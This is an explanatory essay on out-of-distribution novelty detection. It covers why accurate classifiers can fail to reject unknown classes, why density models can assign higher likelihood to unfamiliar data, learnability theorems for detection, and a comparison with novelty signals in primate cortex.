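Suppose a classifier has to separate red squares from blue squares. It learns one feature, f, which is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and its logits are 5f for "red square" and −5f for "blue square". It gets every training and test image right.

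Now the classifier receives a red circle. The feature is 1, the maximum logit is 5 and the softmax probability of "red square" is 0.99995, exactly as for a red square. Distance to the class mean or a Weibull curve would not separate the two shapes either, because every score computed from f is the same for both. The AUROC for red circles against the known squares is therefore 50%. Accuracy is already 100%, so the AUROC can't be improved by making the classifier more accurate.

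A classifier can therefore be perfectly accurate on known classes while its features lack the information needed to reject unknown ones. The example doesn't show how often this happens. Real networks start from random weights and usually retain some information about shape, even when classification doesn't require it.

A different training objective could help. If the network also had to reconstruct its input, its decoder would probably draw the circle badly, because it would have been trained only on squares. But whether the classifier should reject the circle depends on what the labels mean, as with the Labrador and the British Shorthair. If they mean "red thing" and "blue thing", it should accept the circle.

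*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* contains a real version of the example. A ResNet-18 trained to separate aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10 reached 95% accuracy, but its training did not require it to learn how cats differ from dogs. When it was tested on dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%.

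### The reply from fine-grained classes

Useful classifiers usually have more than two classes, and when many classes are similar, no single property separates them all. If the training set also contains red triangles, colour is no longer enough. The network has to learn something about shape, and what it learns may also distinguish a circle.

A network trained to tell squares from triangles may or may not learn features that mark a circle as new. If it counts corners, the circle would get an unusual value, but if it only checks for a pointed top, it would classify the circle as a square. Adding more classes doesn't necessarily force a network to learn a rich description of objects. In principle, ten yes-or-no features are enough to separate all 1,000 ImageNet classes, since they give 1,024 combinations.

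In practice networks learn far more than the minimum, probably because many weak cues are more reliable together than a few strong ones. Rejection also improved in the experiments with finer bird labels and with extra CIFAR-100 classes, which supports the reply. But the by-product view then becomes a claim about how many distinctions a network has to learn. Accuracy on a fixed set of classes is only a rough guide to that, since a network that is 99% accurate on two classes may have learned less about objects than one that is 70% accurate on a thousand.

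### The wrong-questions critique

One argument for treating novelty detection as a separate capability is that training rewards a classifier only for separating the known classes, so the classifier may discard the details that make an unknown object different. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* adds that the usual scores measure something other than novelty. Feature distances measure how unusual an input's features are, while logit scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to choose. Both can miss an input from a new class if its features are ordinary and the classifier confidently gives it a known label.

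To measure how much information the features contain, the paper trains a linear classifier on features from both known and unknown images, with the correct answers supplied, which is help a real detector never gets. The paper calls this classifier an oracle and treats its remaining error as irreducible. Even with the largest network tested, the vision transformer DINOv2 ViT-G/14, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5 points below perfect.

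"Irreducible" is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses. The result gives the by-product view some support, since an oracle error of a little over 5 points means most of the necessary information is in the features. However, DINOv2 learned from a huge collection of unlabeled images, so its features are not a by-product of classification.

Existing scores do much worse than the oracle. With an MSP threshold that accepts 95% of known images, a ResNet-18 accepted 83% of the ImageNet-OOD images and the large DINOv2 model accepted 56%.

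Part of the gap comes from features that don't help distinguish known from unknown images. The paper kept only the few feature directions that gave Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC, again using the unknown images to choose them. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the same score worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist photographs, so choosing which directions to keep requires examples of the unknowns.

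Novelty detectors based on logit scores wrongly reject some known images and accept some novel ones. Some ImageNet photographs contain objects from several known classes, so the classifier is appropriately uncertain about the label. When the known set consisted only of such photographs, AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 60%. The classifier labelled close-up photographs of stripes confidently, and every logit score was near chance at detecting them.

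The problem also occurs outside images. The paper tested a BART language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The model was 96.3% accurate, but a threshold on maximum softmax probability (MSP) that accepted 95% of its usual inputs also accepted 83% of inputs from QNLI, a dataset of questions paired with sentences from Wikipedia.

A common remedy is to train several networks and reject inputs on which they disagree. This doesn't remove the difficulty, because disagreement reflects uncertainty about the right parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate, but new classes don't become rarer when an ecologist photographs more known moths. In a test with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, a related method that models this uncertainty in the final layer became worse at detecting novelty as the training set grew.

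The other remedy is to train on an extra "unknown" class. In the paper, a network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unknown examples, rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups. It did not reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

### How much the critique establishes

A score can help detect novelty without measuring it directly, just as doctors use temperature as a sign of infection because the two often go together. The maximum logit is useful in this way if unknown objects usually lack the features of known classes. The critique shows that this relationship can fail, although the benchmark results show that it often holds. The critique also acknowledges that pre-training on many classes generally improves detection.

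Balachandran (2026) largely agrees with the critique in *Decodable but Not Detectable* and measures a similar gap. Balachandran switches off random sets of a transformer's attention heads, the units that combine information from different parts of the input, and records how the output changes. In 19 settings across seven datasets, a linear classifier trained on labelled unknowns separated them from known inputs with an AUROC between 87% and 100%, but no detector fitted to known data alone closed the gap.

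The gap between the ordinary detectors and the linear classifier varied widely. When office memos were the unknown class in a set of scanned documents, the best ordinary detector reached 93.7% and the linear classifier 98.5%. When the unknown class was a newsgroup about Mac hardware, the ordinary detectors scored between 51% and 60%, and the linear classifier 88.2%. The network had kept much of the information that distinguished the new topic, but the known topics alone were not enough to locate it. This supports the claim that rejection needs no features of its own, though it doesn't help someone who has no examples of the unknown class.

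A flawed test can make a detector appear to have a limit of this kind. In an earlier version of the memo test, the "unknown" memos were also in the data used to train the network and fit the detector. One detector had an AUROC of 32.6%, worse than chance, because it correctly scored the memos as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data, its AUROC rose to 91.1%.

### Density models that prefer the unknown

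If training a classifier to separate known classes does not prepare it to detect new ones, the obvious alternative is a density model, which estimates how probable each input is under the training data. A density model is trained without labels, so its training does not favor discarding information that doesn't help tell the known classes apart.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 and then tested it on SVHN house numbers. They report bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so lower means more probable.

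| Training data | Test images from the same dataset | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST digits) |

The density model, trained on CIFAR-10, assigned higher probability to images of house numbers than to the kind of image it had trained on. The difference was about 1.07 bits per value, or roughly 3,300 bits per image, since each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Two other kinds of density model also assigned higher probability to the house numbers. In experiments by Hein and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had done much better on the same pair of datasets, with an AUROC of 85%.

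A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. If the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the log density at x is −x²/2 plus a constant. The −x²/2 term averages −0.5 for the training data, but −0.125 for new data with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.5. The new data score higher because they stay closer to the centre. Nalisnick and colleagues found that SVHN similarly has about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but less variation. Reducing an image's contrast also raised its likelihood, and averaging five models made almost no difference.

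A density model that fits the known data better can be worse at detecting unknown inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives an example in which known and unknown data follow normal distributions with means 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 1. A model with the correct mean of 0 reaches an AUROC of about 85.5%, because it scores large negative values as likely unknown even though unknown inputs almost never fall there. A model with its mean far below zero fits the known data very poorly, but it reaches 92.1% because it ranks larger values as more likely to be unknown.

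The probability that an input is unknown depends on the ratio p(x | unknown) / p(x | known), and a density model estimates only the denominator. The paper also found that, on the features of an ImageNet classifier, making a density model fit the known features less well steadily improved its detection of new classes. So for density models too, a better fit to the known classes does not automatically improve novelty detection.

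Density also doesn't indicate which differences matter. Suppose a training set is half dogs and half cats, with 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds, each equally common within its species. A density model over breeds gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed, so every dog seems more novel than any cat. If the aim is to detect other animals, the model should ignore breed.

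One response is to estimate density on a classifier's features, as OpenHybrid does, but detection then depends again on what the classifier has learned. Other work still uses generative models. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) notes that a classifier's features are not always the best ones for detection, and uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. However, when a diffusion model trained on ImageNet was tested using its training loss, it detected iNaturalist photographs fairly well but failed badly on textures, because it could often reconstruct them accurately.

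These failures show that designing a model to detect novelty doesn't guarantee that it will, but they don't prove that novelty detection is a by-product of classification.

### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when any algorithm could learn to detect unknown inputs. They consider a collection of situations, each with one distribution of known inputs and one of unknown inputs. The algorithm trains only on known inputs. Detection is learnable if some algorithm can come as close as you like to the best achievable result in every situation, given enough examples.

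Novelty detection is not learnable if every possible situation is allowed, because known and unknown inputs may overlap and the training data are the same whether or not they do. For example, an ecologist cannot tell from photographs of known moths whether an undiscovered species looks identical to one of them.

Fang and colleagues prove that, even when known and unknown inputs do not overlap, detection with fully connected networks of a fixed design is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. If it is infinite, unknown inputs can always lie in gaps between the training examples.

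They also give a condition that is necessary and sufficient when there are finitely many possible known distributions and the inputs are bounded. For each known distribution, a single rule must come close to the lowest possible error on the known inputs and on every unknown distribution that might accompany them. The colour classifier fails this condition because no rule based on colour alone does well on both red circles and red squares, even though rejecting everything makes no mistakes on the circles and accepting everything makes none on the squares.

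Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, place no limit on the kind of detection rule and let the number of examples needed vary from one situation to another. Even then, a lack of overlap between known and unknown inputs is not enough to make detection learnable. It becomes learnable if a gap of known size separates every known input from every unknown one.

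The algorithm for this case is simple. Suppose the known moths in the training set have wingspans of 38, 40 and 42 mm, and every unknown moth differs from every possible known moth by more than 3 mm. No unknown moth can measure between 35 and 45 mm, so the system accepts moths in that range and rejects all others. More examples extend the accepted range until it covers nearly all known moths. The theory of open space risk uses much the same balls around training examples, but here an assumption about the unknowns justifies the radius.

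Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is learnable without a gap if there is no overlap and either the known or the unknown inputs have a sufficiently smooth density. They suggest that practical methods may work because real data and benchmarks have properties like these.

The theorems imply that every detector relies on an assumption about how unknown inputs differ from known ones. They apply to both classifier scores and density models, so they don't settle whether detection is a separate capability. Detection by maximum logit, for example, relies on the assumption that unknown objects lack the features of known classes. The difference must also exist in the space where the system measures distance. The colour classifier has only one feature, so a red square and a red circle are at distance zero from each other.

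### Novelty as missing familiarity

Dietterich and Guyer end their paper by asking whether a deep network can detect novelty by anything other than the absence of familiar features. They suspect it cannot if its training data contain no novel classes, because it has no opportunity to learn features for them.

They compare this with a 1970 experiment in which Blakemore and Cooper raised kittens surrounded by only vertical or only horizontal black and white lines. When someone later shook a rod, a kitten raised with vertical lines played with it if it was upright and ignored it if it was horizontal. A kitten raised with horizontal lines did the reverse. The kittens seemed unable to see a kind of variation they had not encountered early in life.

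Dietterich and Guyer suggest training a detector for "interesting image content" of any kind. If it finds an object in a region where few learned features are active, the object may be new. This could help when a known and an unknown moth appear in the same photograph. But the method still relies on the absence of familiar features to identify the object as new, so it would not help with the red circle, which activates the colour feature as strongly as a red square does.

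Broad pre-training can partly overcome this problem. A network that has learned about round objects elsewhere can respond to the circle's roundness, even though no known class in the current task is round. The system could then reject the circle because it detects that roundness.

*Visual novelty, curiosity, and intrinsic reward in machine learning and the brain* (Jaegle, Mehrpour and Rust, 2019) reviews recordings from primate inferotemporal cortex, an area that represents objects and scenes. The firing rates of many neurons there can be treated as a vector whose direction indicates what an image shows and whose length seems to indicate whether the animal has seen it before. New images produce longer vectors, which shrink as the images become familiar. Small classifiers do the reverse and produce longer feature vectors for known classes.

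For example, two neurons might fire 30 and 10 times in response to a new image, and 24 and 8 times when the animal sees it again. The ratio stays at 3 to 1, so the image remains recognisable, while the total falls from 40 to 32. A weighted sum of firing rates can therefore detect novelty without interfering with recognition.

The comparison is limited because "novel" here means an image the animal has not seen before, not an object from a new class. A new photograph of a familiar dog would count as novel, although the reduced response partly carries over to similar images. The reduction also depends on recent experience and lasts minutes to hours after a single viewing. An ordinary classifier has no equivalent, because processing a test image does not change it.

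Still, the recordings show that a system can use the same neurons to represent identity and novelty but need a separate process to produce the novelty signal. In the brain, that process is a change in the neurons' responses after each exposure. Jaegle and colleagues think this process helps animals explore and learn where rewards are rare, and they doubt that its main purpose is to detect new objects.
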